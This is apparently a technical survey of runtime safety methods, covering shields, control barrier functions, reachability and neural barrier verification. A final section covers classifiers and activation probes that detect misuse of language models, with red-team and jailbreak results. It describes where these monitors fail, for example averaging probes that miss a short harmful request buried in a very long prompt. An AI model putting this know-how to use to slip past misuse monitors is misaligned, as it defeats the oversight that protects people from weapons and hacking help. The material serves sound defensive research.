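Until recently, anyone who wanted a shield for a learning agent had to connect specialist software to it by hand. Pranger and Könighofer's older tool, Tempest, produced a lookup table that users had to decode themselves. With TempestPy, adding a shield takes a few lines of Python. The user supplies the environment model, the safety property and a threshold, and the program computes the risks once and attaches the shield to the agent.

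The model is still the difficult part, because the user has to write it in a specialised language, decide what to leave out, and supply the function that translates observations into model states. For practice, Pranger and Könighofer provide a set of small grid worlds for which the program writes the model automatically. This guarantees that the model matches the simulated world, which is not possible with a physical robot.

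In one of these worlds, an agent crosses slippery tiles beside lava. Agents whose shields used a threshold of 1 percent or 0.1 percent had few accidents from the beginning of training. An agent without a shield eventually earned a reasonable score but kept falling into the lava throughout training. In another world, an opponent tries to catch the agent. The shield used a threshold of zero and assumed worst-case moves by the opponent. The shielded agent soon learned to reach its goal and consistently avoided capture, while an unshielded agent never learned to get away.

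TempestPy still lists every state individually, which limits it to small models. Pranger and Könighofer plan to move to symbolic methods, which handle large groups of states together. The decision diagrams that Boniol and colleagues built for ACAS Xu are also symbolic, but they compress an existing table. A symbolic version of TempestPy would have to compute the risks without writing out the full table.

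## Barrier functions: a safety proof checked as one inequality

A formula such as the stopping-distance check v² ≤ 2d covers every state at once, while a table has to list them one at a time. But this check only determines whether the car can still stop, so a driver could accelerate freely until the last safe moment, when the computer would have to brake as hard as possible. A *control barrier function* also measures how much margin is left, so the computer can restrict the driver gradually as the margin shrinks.

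### The condition

A control barrier function h assigns a number to every state x, and the certified set consists of the states where h(x) ≥ 0. Ames, Coogan and colleagues (2019), in *Control Barrier Functions*, apply the idea to systems that change according to

ẋ = f(x) + g(x)u

The dot stands for a rate of change. The term f(x) is what the system does on its own, u is the control (such as acceleration or steering), and g(x) converts the control into a change of state. Since h depends on the state, it changes at the rate

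ḣ(x, u) = ∇h(x) · (f(x) + g(x)u)

where the gradient ∇h(x) lists how sensitive h is to each state variable. For h to prove safety, two conditions must hold:

1. Every state in the certified set satisfies the specification.
2. In every state of the certified set, at least one available control u satisfies ḣ(x, u) ≥ −γh(x).

The designers choose the rate constant γ. With γ = 1 per second, h may fall at up to 20 units per second when it is 20, up to 2 when it is 2, and not at all when it is 0. Ames and colleagues allow any strictly increasing function of h that is zero at zero in place of γh.

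Engineers prove both conditions offline. At runtime, the computer only has to test the inequality for the current state and the proposed control. This keeps the system safe indefinitely for two reasons. First, if h never falls faster than γh, then after t seconds it is still at least h(0)e^(−γt), which never drops below zero. Second, the computer always has a permitted control available, because the offline proof showed that every state in the certified set has one and the system stays in that set. The theorem also requires that the controller's commands don't jump and that the gradient of h isn't zero on the boundary of the set.

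Nagumo showed in the 1940s that a system stays inside a set if h doesn't fall at the set's boundary. Several later methods, including early barrier certificates, required that h never fall anywhere in the set, which is much stricter than necessary. The newer condition lets h fall deep inside the set and becomes Nagumo's condition at the boundary. If noise or a modelling error pushes the system slightly outside, h becomes negative and the inequality requires it to rise, so a controller that satisfies the inequality steers the system back.

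If the proposed control fails the test, the computer looks for the nearest control that passes:

minimise ½‖u − u₀‖² subject to ḣ(x, u) ≥ −γh(x)

Here u₀ is the proposed control. This is a *quadratic program*, a kind of optimisation that computers solve quickly, because the quantity to minimise is a squared distance and the constraint is linear in u. With a single constraint and no limits on the control, the answer is a formula. Let b = ∇h(x)·g(x), and let s be the amount by which the proposed control falls short of the inequality. The corrected control is

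u = u₀ + (s/‖b‖²) b

### Working through the braking example

Suppose a car is d metres from a stationary obstacle and driving towards it at v metres per second. Its brakes can slow it by at most a metres per second squared. Full braking stops the car in v/a seconds. Its average speed during that time is v/2, so it travels v²/(2a) metres. The gap left after full braking is therefore

h = d − v²/(2a)

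The check from the first section, v² ≤ 2d, is the condition h ≥ 0 with a = 1.

Now let u be the car's acceleration, which is negative when it brakes. The gap changes at the rate −v and the speed at the rate u, so v²/(2a) changes at the rate vu/a. This gives

ḣ = −v − vu/a

Putting this into ḣ ≥ −γh and solving for u gives the runtime check:

u ≤ a(γh/v − 1)

With a = 5 m/s², v = 20 m/s and γ = 1 per second, the car needs 40 metres to stop, and the limits are:

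| Gap d (m) | h (m) | Highest permitted acceleration (m/s²) |
|---|---|---|
| 80 | 40 | 5 |
| 60 | 20 | 0 |
| 50 | 10 | −2.5 |
| 40 | 0 | −5 |
| 30 | −10 | −7.5 |

At 60 metres the car may hold its speed but not accelerate. At 50 metres it must brake at 2.5 m/s² or more, and at 40 metres it must brake fully. While h is at least zero, the limit never drops below −a, so full braking is always permitted, which proves the second condition for this car. At 30 metres the limit is below −a, so the car cannot brake hard enough and will crash. Under the older rule that h may never fall, the limit would be u ≤ −a, so the car would have to brake fully however far away the obstacle was.

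The general formula gives the same results. If the driver asks for an acceleration of 2 m/s² at 50 metres, ḣ would be −20 − 8 = −28, but the inequality requires at least −10, so s = 18. Since b = −v/a = −4, the corrected control is 2 − 18 × 4/16 = −2.5 m/s².

If the driver keeps pressing the accelerator from 60 metres onwards, the braking builds up smoothly. After one second the car is moving at 18.2 m/s and braking at about 3.0 m/s², and after two seconds, moving at 14.6 m/s and braking at about 4.1 m/s². A Simplex-style switch would have let the driver accelerate a little longer and then braked at 5 m/s² all at once.

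The rate constant γ affects when the car starts braking but doesn't change the certified set. With γ = 2, the car may still accelerate at 5 m/s² at 60 metres and hold its speed at 50 metres, so it has to brake harder later. With γ = 0.5, it must already brake at 2.5 m/s² at 60 metres.

The guarantee assumes that the computer enforces the inequality continuously, but a real computer acts at intervals. Suppose γ is 20 and the computer checks every 0.1 seconds. At a gap of 42 metres, h is 2 and the formula permits an acceleration of 5 m/s². After 0.1 seconds at that acceleration, h is about −2 and the car can no longer stop in time. With γ = 1, the formula requires braking at 4.5 m/s², and h is still 1.8 after the interval. *Unified Overview of Safety Certificate Functions* (Wang, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) therefore gives a separate version of the condition for systems that act in discrete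 steps.

### Finding a function that respects the limits of the controls

A function that looks reasonable can easily fail the second condition. In *Control Barrier Function Based Quadratic Programs for Safety Critical Systems*, Ames, Xu and colleagues (2016) designed an adaptive cruise control, which holds a set speed unless the car gets too close to the one in front. They began with a common rule of thumb, a gap of at least 1.8 seconds, which gives h = d − 1.8v. This is a valid barrier function if there is no limit on how hard the car can brake. In their first simulation, the car kept the required gap but accelerated and braked more sharply than the usual comfort limits allow.

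The braking example shows why this can be dangerous. At 20 m/s, the rule requires a gap of 36 metres, but a car that brakes at no more than 5 m/s² needs 40 metres to stop for a stationary obstacle. A car 36 metres away therefore satisfies the rule but will crash. To stay within the rule, it would have to brake at 11 m/s². Ames and colleagues derived two new functions that account for the braking limit. One gives the largest certified set possible in a model without rolling resistance, while the other is simpler but leaves out some safe states.

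They used the same reasoning for lane keeping. A typical car can drift about 0.9 metres from the centre of a US lane before leaving it. If the car is y metres off centre, drifting further out at speed w, and can accelerate sideways at no more than a, the function is h = (0.9 − y) − w²/(2a). This is the braking formula applied to sideways motion, with the edge of the lane as the obstacle.

The cruise control's optimisation also includes the goal of reaching the set speed. The program may miss this goal at a penalty but may not violate the safety inequality. When the set speed would bring the car too close to a slower one, the car settles at the slower car's speed.

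The 2019 overview by Ames and colleagues gives a general recipe for deriving h. The designers choose an evasive manoeuvre, such as braking or swerving, and define h(x) as the lowest safety margin reached if the system performs that manoeuvre from state x. For a braking car, the gap is smallest when the car comes to rest, so h is d − v²/(2a). Under mild technical conditions, h is a valid barrier function because the manoeuvre is a permitted control in every certified state. The certified set may be smaller than necessary if a different manoeuvre would have worked better.

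For most systems, nobody can write the lowest margin as a formula. A computer can simulate the manoeuvre instead, but the quadratic program also needs the gradient of h, and estimating it takes a lot of computation when there are many state variables. For systems described by polynomials, one method searches for a polynomial h and proves the conditions by rewriting them as sums of squares, which can't be negative.

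Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, used the recipe on a modified F-16 fighter jet whose model has eight state variables. The evasive manoeuvre was a level 180-degree turn. Engineers specified offline a small set of states in which the manoeuvre counts as complete and the aircraft is safe. In flight, the computer simulated the turn from the current state to see whether the aircraft would reach that set without breaking a limit. To avoid calculating gradients, the system blended the pilot's command with the turn:

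command = (1 − λ) × pilot's command + λ × manoeuvre, with λ = e^(−βh)

The constant β sets how early the system starts to intervene. Far from any limit, λ is close to zero and the pilot flies the aircraft normally. At h = 0, λ is 1 and the manoeuvre has full control. With blending, the correction is no longer guaranteed to be the smallest possible, but in the model the aircraft still stays inside the certified set.

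The aircraft completed 14 test scenarios in September 2024. In one, the pilot tried to climb through a ceiling of 22,700 feet and then descend through a floor of 18,700 feet, and the aircraft stayed between them. In another, the pilot pulled hard on the stick while the system limited the load to between 0.2 and 4 times normal gravity. The measured load exceeded the limit by fractions of a g, which was far less than the pilot had asked for. The paper attributes this to the delay between a command and the aircraft's response. The model used a simple form of delay that never overshoots, so limiting the commands was enough to guarantee the load limit exactly in the model, but not in flight.

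### The largest certified set

A barrier function proves that the states in its certified set are safe, but doesn't establish that the states outside are unsafe. *Hamilton–Jacobi reachability* settles both questions. It starts from a function l(x), the distance between the current state and the nearest violation, and defines the value of a state as

V(x) = the highest value, over all possible controls, of the lowest l along the future path

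The system can be controlled to avoid every violation from state x if and only if V(x) ≥ 0. The states with V(x) ≥ 0 therefore form the largest set that can be certified for the model.

For the braking car, l is the gap. Full braking keeps the gap as large as possible, and the smallest gap during that braking is d − v²/(2a). The barrier function from the worked example is therefore the value function itself, and its certified set includes every safe state. Such exact solutions are rare. *Robust Control Barrier-Value Functions for Safety-Critical Control* (2021) notes that barrier functions usually have to be crafted by hand and often cover only part of the safe region.

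Numerical solvers can compute V without a formula. They put a grid over the state space and extend the horizon step by step, much like the recursion for a shield, until the values stop changing. *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability* (2017) explains that the method also handles disturbances of limited size, such as wind, but that the amount of computation grows exponentially with the number of state variables. With 50 grid points per variable and four bytes per point, five variables take 1.25 gigabytes, six take 62.5 gigabytes and seven take over three terabytes. *Learning Reachability-Based Safety Representations for Real-Time Robot Navigation* (2026) puts the practical limit at five or six variables. Even small problems take seconds to minutes, so developers run the computation offline and reuse the result.

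Wang and colleagues compare the two approaches using a small car on a race track, with five state variables for its two position coordinates, heading, speed and rate of turn. With the value function, a computer can leave the driver alone until the car reaches the edge of the certified set, then switch to the safest control. This restricts the driver as little as possible, but the controls switch rapidly back and forth if the driver keeps steering towards the edge. A barrier function avoids this by intervening earlier and more gently. The 2021 paper combines the advantages by computing a barrier function that covers the largest safe set.

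For systems with few variables and a known model, Wang and colleagues recommend the numerical solver when the certified set should be as large as possible. A hand-derived barrier function takes almost no computation, but limits on the controls make it harder to design. Both methods can sometimes be extended to larger systems by splitting them into parts or using a simplified model. For systems with too many variables for these extensions, Wang and colleagues recommend training a neural network.

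### Training a neural barrier function

A neural barrier function is a network that takes the state as input and outputs h. Vertovec, Mathiesen and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Verification of Neural Control Barrier Functions Using Linear Bound Propagation*, train theirs in two phases. In the first, the network learns to output positive values for safe states and negative values for unsafe ones. The loss penalises values on the wrong side of zero or too close to it, with an extra penalty for the unsafe states with the highest values.

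The second phase adds the inequality, because a state can satisfy the specification even when a crash is already unavoidable. At each sampled state, the program calculates ḣ for the best available control and penalises the network if ḣ + γh is negative. This trains the network to give negative values to states where a crash is unavoidable. Many developers also run a verifier between rounds of training and add any state it finds that breaks a condition to the training data.

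A trained network is only a candidate barrier function, because the safety theorem requires the conditions to hold in every state and training tests only a sample. A flaw that occupies one ten-millionth of the state space has about a 90 percent chance of being missed by a million random samples. It can still matter, because a system doesn't visit states at random. A controller designed to get as much done as possible may repeatedly approach the edge of the certified set, where a single gap is enough to let the system out. Once outside, the system can be in a state where no control prevents an accident.

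An unverified network can still give useful warnings, as any other classifier can, but checking one inequality no longer guarantees that the system will stay safe at all future times.

### Verifying the network

A verifier has to prove a statement about infinitely many states. One option is an *SMT solver*, a program that searches for values that satisfy a logical formula containing arithmetic. Engineers use it to look for a state that violates the conditions, and if it proves that none exists, the network is verified. This becomes slow for large networks because the formula contains every neuron.

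Vertovec and colleagues replace the exact formula with simpler bounds. They divide the state space into triangles, or the equivalent shapes in higher dimensions. Within each one, they put a linear lower bound and a linear upper bound on the network's output. They bound the gradient and the system's equations in the same way. A linear function on a triangle takes its highest and lowest values at the corners, so a few calculations there cover every point inside.

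The inequality also contains products, because ḣ multiplies the gradient by the system's rate of change. A standard technique called McCormick relaxation puts linear bounds on those. Suppose p lies between 1 and 2, and q between 3 and 5. Then (p − 1)(q − 3) can't be negative, and multiplying it out gives

pq ≥ 3p + q − 3

At p = 2 and q = 5, the bound is 8, while the true product is 10. Halving both ranges reduces the largest possible error from 2 to 0.5, so the bounds become more accurate as the regions shrink.

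If the lower bound satisfies the conditions, the verifier has proved the region. If the upper bound violates them somewhere, the verifier has found a counterexample, and the network isn't a barrier function. Otherwise the bounds are too loose to decide, so the verifier splits the region along its longest edge and tries again. Most splitting happens where h or the margin in the inequality is close to zero.

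The researchers tested the method on six systems with two to four state variables each, and compared it with the SMT solver dReal:

| Neurons in each hidden layer | Regions examined | Time with linear bounds | Time with dReal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64, 64 | 1,432 | 1.66 s | 635 s |
| 64, 64 | 3,554 | 5.83 s | 1,820 s |
| 64, 64 | 25,446 | 25.4 s | timed out |
| 128, 256, 128 | 9,142 | 145 s | timed out |
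| 64, 64, 8 | 4,608 | 5.86 s | not applicable |
| 64, 64 | 3,026,098 | 2,147 s | not applicable |

The method verified all six networks. In the first case it was over 380 times faster than dReal, although it also used a graphics processor. The table shows that verification can take long either because each region is slow to check or because there are many regions. The largest network took about 16 milliseconds per region, while the others took between 0.7 and 1.6. The hardest case had one of the smaller networks but needed three million regions. The method therefore handles larger networks fairly well, but a difficult system can still multiply the number of regions by thousands. These experiments do not show how it would perform on systems with six or more variables.

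A network with four inputs and two hidden layers of 64 neurons has about 4,400 connection weights, so evaluating it at runtime takes only a few thousand multiplications. By comparison, a grid with 50 points for each of four variables would have 6.25 million entries. The verification, which took 36 minutes in the hardest case, doesn't have to be repeated unless the network, the system model or the limits on the controls change.

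### Asking a language model for the function

A language model doesn't have to be trustworthy to propose a barrier function, because a verifier can check the function without knowing where it came from. Similarly, in proof-carrying code, the kernel checks the proof regardless of who wrote it. *BarrierBench* (Taheri, Taban and colleagues, 2025) tested this approach on 100 systems with one to eight state variables. In 68 of them, the model also had to design the controller.

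The functions in this benchmark are barrier certificates with the sign reversed, so safe states have values of zero or less. One of the systems has four variables and settles at the point (4.5, 1.5, 0, 0). The proposed function was

B = (x₁ − 4.5)² + (x₂ − 1.5)² + x₃² + x₄² − 25

B is negative inside a ball of radius 5 around that point. The system starts inside the ball and always moves closer to the centre, while the nearest unsafe state is 8.7 units away. Every possible path therefore stays inside the ball and never reaches the unsafe region.

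With a single prompt, Claude Sonnet 4 solved 41 of the 100 problems and ChatGPT-4o solved 17. The researchers then built a system around the models. It first looks for a similar problem it has already solved and gives the model that solution as an example. It then tests the model's proposed function on 5,000 sampled states, which rules out many bad candidates with little computation, and sends the rest to an SMT solver. If a candidate fails, the system tells the model which condition the candidate violated, and the model tries again, first adjusting the numbers and later the form of the function. With this system, Claude Sonnet 4 solved 90 problems and ChatGPT-4o solved 46.

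Most of the improvement came from repeated attempts. Claude Sonnet 4 solved 49 problems on its first attempt with the system, only eight more than with a single prompt, and another 41 on later attempts. The ten unsolved problems involved complicated combinations of trigonometric and exponential terms. For some of them the model found no valid function, while for others the solver timed out or returned an inconclusive result.

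Newer models have replaced both of these, so the success rates are weak evidence of what language models can do now. A better model would help with the first kind of failure, but the second depends on the solver. The benchmark may also be easier than some practical problems. In the paper's controller example, the control can take any value, whereas the braking limit was the main difficulty in designing the cruise control.

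### Verifying only what lies ahead

Henzinger and colleagues object to checking the whole state space. Suppose a safety condition can change by at most L per unit of distance in the state space, and engineers want to know its value to within c everywhere. Their grid points can then be at most about c/L apart, so a d-dimensional cube with sides of length 1 needs about (L/c)^d points. The system's actual path is a line, so checking a path of length 1 needs only about L/c points, however many variables there are. With L/c = 100 and six variables, the path needs about a hundred points and the cube about a trillion, as in the first section.

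The argument is weaker against the method of Vertovec and colleagues than against a uniform grid, because their method makes regions small only where it has to, and needed just 1,432 of them in its easiest case. The L/c figure also assumes that the path is known in advance. A monitor in flight has to allow for every path the satellite might take, and these paths fill a region with as many dimensions as the state space. The region is small if the monitor looks only a short way ahead, as online shielding does, but it grows with the horizon.

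The monitor calculates the region from the current state and the known limits on the satellite's thrust, without access to the controller. If the region contains no unsafe state, the check ends. Otherwise, the monitor searches between the current state and an unsafe one for a point on the edge of the certified set, where h = 0. It then verifies the network around that point and works outwards along the edge.

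This is fast because each neuron in the network either passes on its input or outputs zero. As long as the same neurons are active, the network is a linear function and the safety conditions reduce to linear inequalities. The monitor verifies one of these linear regions at a time, then moves to neighbouring regions, where exactly one neuron has switched on or off. It checks slightly further ahead than the required horizon to compensate for computation time.

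Static verification, whose times are given in the first section, runs once, whereas the monitor has to compute at every step. With a 20-second lookahead, the monitor took about 4.1 milliseconds per step for the smallest network, whose static proof took 50 seconds, and 8.2 milliseconds for the next, whose proof took 253 seconds. At those rates, the monitor's total computing time exceeds that of the static proof after about 21 minutes of flight for the smallest network and 51 minutes for the next. The monitor therefore needs less computation for a short mission, but the static proof needs less for a satellite in constant use or a fleet with the same network, if the verifier can complete it.

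The monitor's main advantage is that it works when static verification fails. It can also confirm that a faulty network is good enough for a particular flight, since the faults may lie in states the satellite never approaches. So Henzinger and colleagues describe the two methods as complementary.

An operator who relies on the monitor alone has no safety assurance before launch. Static verification took only six seconds to show that the largest network in the study, with 16 layers of 16 neurons, was faulty. The monitor, with a four-second lookahead, raised no warning about that network in 98 percent of the simulated approaches.

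The operator also gives up assurance beyond the horizon. A static proof covers the satellite's path for as long as the model is accurate, but a four-second check covers only the next four seconds. The horizon should be at least as long as the fallback needs to bring the satellite to safety, or warnings could come too late. Someone has to work out that time before launch.

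## Small classifiers trained on expensive labels and red-teaming

A barrier function requires an exact specification, and nobody has one for harmful requests to a language model. Developers can instead collect examples of harmful and harmless conversations, label them using a lot of computing and expert time, and train a small classifier to run on every conversation.

### From written rules to labelled examples

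Anthropic, which develops the language model Claude, starts with a "constitution", a set of plain-language rules about what the model may help with. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* gives the example that Claude should help with college chemistry homework but not with making Schedule 1 chemicals, which include chemical weapons. The developers use the rules to generate synthetic conversations as training data.

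The company Reflection AI put more of its effort into the labels. *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (Alfano, Stein and colleagues, 2026) describes a classifier trained to detect people using the company's model, Beam, for hacking. The team started from public catalogues of hacking techniques and decided when each one counts as harmful. Writing a software patch is always harmless, stealing passwords is always harmful, and scanning a network is harmful only if the purpose is malicious. A language model acting as an automated red-teamer then played the user and tried to get Beam to do harmful things. Given 256 queries for each of 100 harmful objectives, it succeeded with 84, while an older automated method succeeded with 54. Its successful attacks are useful training data because they contain harmful answers as well as harmful requests.

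Long conversations are rarely harmful throughout. Half of those in the training data had more than 18,600 tokens (words or parts of words), and many contained refusals and ordinary work. Alfano and colleagues therefore had a language model divide each conversation into chunks of a single request, action or explanation. A language model then answered a fixed series of questions about the company's policy for each chunk. If an answer was uncertain, the procedure moved to more specific questions or followed both branches. They labelled a chunk only if every branch led to the same verdict. This produced 1.04 million labelled chunks, about 234,000 of them harmful. The procedure needs several model calls per chunk, which would be too slow and expensive in live use, but the developers only have to run it once.

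Harmless examples need as much care as harmful ones. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels et al., 2026), a study of Google's language model, used requests that security experts had collected because they look like attacks but aren't. One example is a request to explain how a well-known data breach happened. Without such examples, a classifier could do well in training by flagging everything that mentions hacking.

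Some detectors need no labels. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) picked out individual neurons in a language model that respond to harmful text. As detectors, these neurons generally worked better than keyword searches, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples.

### Setting the threshold

A trained classifier gives each conversation a score, and the developers must choose the threshold above which a conversation counts as harmful. If they will accept one false alarm per thousand harmless conversations, they can score 100,000 harmless conversations and set the threshold so that only the 100 highest scores are above it. The detection rate is the share of harmful conversations that score above that threshold.

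The choice of harmless conversations matters as much as the permitted false-alarm rate. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026), which presents Anthropic's newer system, sets most thresholds to flag 0.1 percent of WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations. Alfano and colleagues let their classifier flag 5 percent of harmless conversations that are hard to tell from hacking. At that setting, it flagged only 0.56 percent of 3,217 ordinary programming sessions. Kramár and colleagues minimise a weighted error that counts a false alarm on ordinary traffic ten times as much as a miss, because attacks are very rare. Detection rates from the three studies therefore can't be compared directly.

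### Why the result is not a proof

The evidence that a classifier works is an error rate measured on test examples, and that rate applies only to similar cases. People who want to misuse a model can search for requests the classifier misses. If it misses 1 percent of the attacks in a test, someone who finds one of those attacks can reuse it and get through every time.

Red-teaming gives better evidence about such people because the testers search for misses. It measures how much effort it takes to find one. But the result depends on the testers' skill, tools and patience, and a more determined group may find misses that the testers did not.

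### Copying a classifier or learning from its labels

*Distillation*, in the strict sense, means training a small model to reproduce the outputs of a larger one. The neural network that Julian and colleagues trained to replace the ACAS Xu table is similar, but it copies a table instead of a model. Cunningham and colleagues distilled a classifier based on Claude Sonnet 4 by training a smaller one to match its score for each training conversation, such as 0.8, instead of a plain "harmful" or "harmless" label. Training on plain labels from the synthetic data gave similar results, so the larger classifier's finer gradations added little in this case.

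Alfano and colleagues trained their small classifier on the final verdict for each chunk. A language model helped to make these labels, but the classifier doesn't imitate any model's scores, so this isn't distillation in the sense used here. The classifier can therefore outperform a large language model that gets one prompt and one call per chunk. On the test set, it detected 93.1 percent of harmful chunks, while Kimi K3, used this way, detected 72.7 percent.

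The same labelling procedure also produced the test labels, so the 93.1 percent measures agreement with that procedure. If the procedure systematically mislabels some kind of request, the classifier will learn the mistake and the test won't reveal it. The researchers also left out every chunk on which the branches disagreed, so the classifier's performance on these less clear cases is unknown.

### Linear probes

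For each token, every layer of a language model computes a long list of numbers, its *activations*, on the way to predicting the next token. A *probe* is a small classifier that takes these numbers as input. The simplest kind, a *linear probe*, is a weighted sum:

s = w · z + b

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−s))

The list z contains the activations, and p is the estimated probability that the content is harmful. Training finds w, which contains one weight for each activation, and the constant b. With three invented activations z = (2, −1, 0.5), weights w = (1.5, 0.5, −2) and b = −0.5, the score is 3 − 0.5 − 1 − 0.5 = 1, and p is 0.73. A real probe does the same with thousands of activations.

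The probe adds almost no computation because the model already computes the activations to produce its answer. For a model with 46 layers and 4,096 activations in each, Cunningham and colleagues count about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token for a probe on all the layers. A separate classifier with 4 billion parameters would take about 8 billion operations, or 21,000 times as many. However, only someone who runs the model has its activations, and a probe fits only the model it was trained on, which causes problems after an update.

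A probe that can interrupt an answer has to score every token as it appears, but its training labels may apply only to whole conversations. If two conversations open with the same harmless question and one later turns harmful, ordinary training would treat the shared opening as harmful in one case and harmless in the other, pushing its predicted probability of harm towards 50 percent. Cunningham and colleagues avoid this by weighting each token's error in proportion to e^s, where s is the probe's score at that token. A token with a score of 3 counts about 400 times as much as one with a score of −3. The probe can therefore rate the opening of the harmful conversation as harmless with almost no penalty. In the harmless conversation, the largest penalty falls on the highest score, which is the most likely to cause a false alarm.

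They also average the scores over 16 tokens, so that a single odd token doesn't stop an answer. Both changes reduced the number of successful attacks in a test on about 7,000 recorded red-team conversations, and combining them worked best. About 1.4 percent of the attacks got through when the classifier read all the layers, and more got through as the researchers removed layers.

Alfano and colleagues label each chunk separately, which deals with the shared opening more directly because the opening gets its own label. In their comparison, chunk labels made a probe better at locating the harmful part of a conversation, while one label per conversation made it better at detecting whether there was harm anywhere. Their own probe, which has about 350,000 parameters and carries a running summary of the conversation from one token to the next, was still improving at a million labelled chunks. Cunningham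 and colleagues, by contrast, found that a quarter of their data was enough for a linear probe. The projects differ in too many ways to tell why, but more labels evidently don't help every design equally.

### Cascades and their arithmetic

A probe doesn't have to decide every case on its own. Kramár and colleagues use a cascade with two thresholds, τ₁ and τ₂:

- If the probe's score is at or below τ₁, allow the request.
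- If the score is at or above τ₂, treat it as harmful.
- If the score lies between them, ask a language model.

Moving the thresholds apart sends more cases to the language model and raises the cost.

Anthropic's cascades have a single threshold for escalation. Conversations that score below it pass, and the rest go to a larger classifier, so the first stage never refuses a request by itself. The designers can therefore set the threshold low, since a false alarm in the first stage uses some extra computation but doesn't bother the user. A low threshold also reduces the number of attacks that pass the first stage and never reach the larger classifier.

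In the two-stage version that Cunningham and colleagues built before they added probes, the first classifier cost about a third as much as the second and escalated about 10 percent of traffic. In the cost formula from the first section, c is 1/3, p is 0.1 and e is 1, leaving aside the offline cost. The total is

1/3 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.43

of the cost of running the second classifier on everything. The first stage accounts for 0.33 of that 0.43, or 77 percent. Escalating fewer cases could therefore save little, because even with no escalation at all the cost would be 0.33.

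The final system removes most of that 0.33 by using a linear probe on Claude's activations, which escalates about 5.5 percent of traffic. If the probe adds no compute, total compute falls from 0.43 to 0.055, a factor of 7.9, which matches the roughly eightfold reduction that Cunningham and colleagues report.

For the escalated cases, the system adds the two scores, with a weight of 0.55 for the probe and 0.45 for the classifier. A probe score of 2 and a classifier score of −3 would give 1.1 − 1.35 = −0.25. Keeping the probe's score helps because the probe and the classifier make different mistakes. On the recorded attacks, the probe's scores were less correlated with the larger classifier's scores than two separate classifiers' scores were with each other. The combination also stopped more attacks than either part alone. The researchers chose the best weights on the same data they tested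 on, which inflates the result, but equal weights did almost as well.

A cascade can also fit inside a single probe. In *Beyond Linear Probes*, Oldfield, Torr and colleagues (2025) start with the weighted sum of activations and add terms for products of two activations, then three, and so on. The computation stops as soon as p is close enough to 0 or 1. They train the terms one order at a time and freeze the earlier ones, so the probe still works as a classifier when it stops early. For some models and categories of harmful prompt, the extra terms raised accuracy by up to 10 percent over a linear probe. With early stopping, the probe performed about as well as with all its terms, while using only slightly more parameters on average than a linear probe. This avoids calling a second language model, but it means that a different model no longer checks the doubtful cases.

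### Constitutional Classifiers and their successors

Anthropic's first system, from 2025, had one classifier for the user's input and another for the model's output. It cut the success rate of jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get past a model's safeguards, from 86 to 4.4 percent. It also raised computing costs by 23.7 percent and the refusal rate for harmless requests by 0.38 percentage points, according to Anthropic.

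The newer work replaces the pair with an *exchange classifier*, which evaluates the output together with the input. It caught more attacks but used 50 percent more compute than the pair, which the cascades then reduced. Cunningham and colleagues had red-teamers test each version with eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They count an attack as a high-risk vulnerability if it gets answers to more than five of the questions with at least half the detail an unguarded model would give.

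| System | Red-team queries | High-risk vulnerabilities | Per thousand queries | Computation (input and output pair = 100) | Production traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input and output pair | 695,000 | 13 | 0.0187 | 100 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 226,000 | 2 | 0.0089 | 150 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage cascade | 569,000 | 5 | 0.0088 | 27.8 | 0.036% |
| Probe and classifier | 198,000 | 1 | 0.0051 | 3.5 | 0.050% |

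The final system needs about a fortieth of the exchange classifier's computation, and Anthropic estimates that its overhead would be roughly 1 percent if it guarded Claude Opus 4. Cascading accounts for only part of the saving. Updating the larger classifier alone cut its computation to a third, so the cascade contributed a factor of about 1.8 to the 5.4-fold saving between the second and third rows, whereas the arithmetic above would give 2.3.

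The 0.05 percent refusal rate comes from a *shadow deployment*, in which the system scored a month of real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 without acting on the scores. Anthropic describes this as an 87 percent drop from 0.38 percent in 2025, or from 3,800 refusals per million requests to 500. However, the researchers' rebuilt version of the older design refused only 0.073 percent of requests, so most of the drop came before the new architecture. The final system also refuses slightly more than the two intermediate ones.

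The evidence on robustness is weaker than it looks in the table because the vulnerability counts are so small. Red-teamers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the final system and found one vulnerability, while the rebuilt older design had 13 in three and a half times as many queries. If both systems had the same true vulnerability rate and every query were an independent trial, a split at least this favourable to the final system would occur about 15 percent of the time. But the queries aren't independent, because testers learn from their failures and reuse what works. The bounties and questions also changed between versions. The rates are consistent with steady improvement, but they don't establish how the last three systems rank.

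No tester in the final system's programme found a universal jailbreak, meaning one that gets detailed answers to all eight questions. Testers in the two-stage cascade's bounty programme didn't find one either, but expert red-teamers outside that programme did, with considerable effort and automated tools. The final system could also have universal jailbreaks that its testers missed.

### Long prompts and the Gemini probes

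Kramár and colleagues trained probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks in prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash. Their main problem was prompt length, because they trained mostly on short prompts, whereas Gemini accepts up to about a million tokens, enough for several software projects.

A probe that averages its scores over the whole prompt misses a short harmful request in a very long prompt because the harmless tokens outweigh it. Suppose a harmful request takes up 100 tokens with a score of 5 each, and 900,000 tokens of harmless code score −1 each. The average is −0.999, compared with −1 without the request. Using the highest score instead catches the request but makes false alarms more likely. If one harmless token in a million gets a high score by accident, 59 percent of harmless prompts of that length will contain at least one such token.

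The measured results show both failures:

| Classifier | Long attacks missed | Long harmless prompts flagged | Red-team attacks missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, average of all tokens | 99.1% | 0.5% | 47.6% |
| Attention probe | 87.9% | 0.0% | 43.4% |
| Attention probe, also trained on long prompts | 1.3% | 1.2% | 35.5% |
| Probe that takes the highest scores (20-part version) | 0.0% | 82.1% | 38.5% |
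| Probe with ten-token windows | 3.0% | 1.2% | 42.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash as classifier | 6.1% | 0.7% | 20.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro as classifier | 13.4% | 0.2% | 33.9% |

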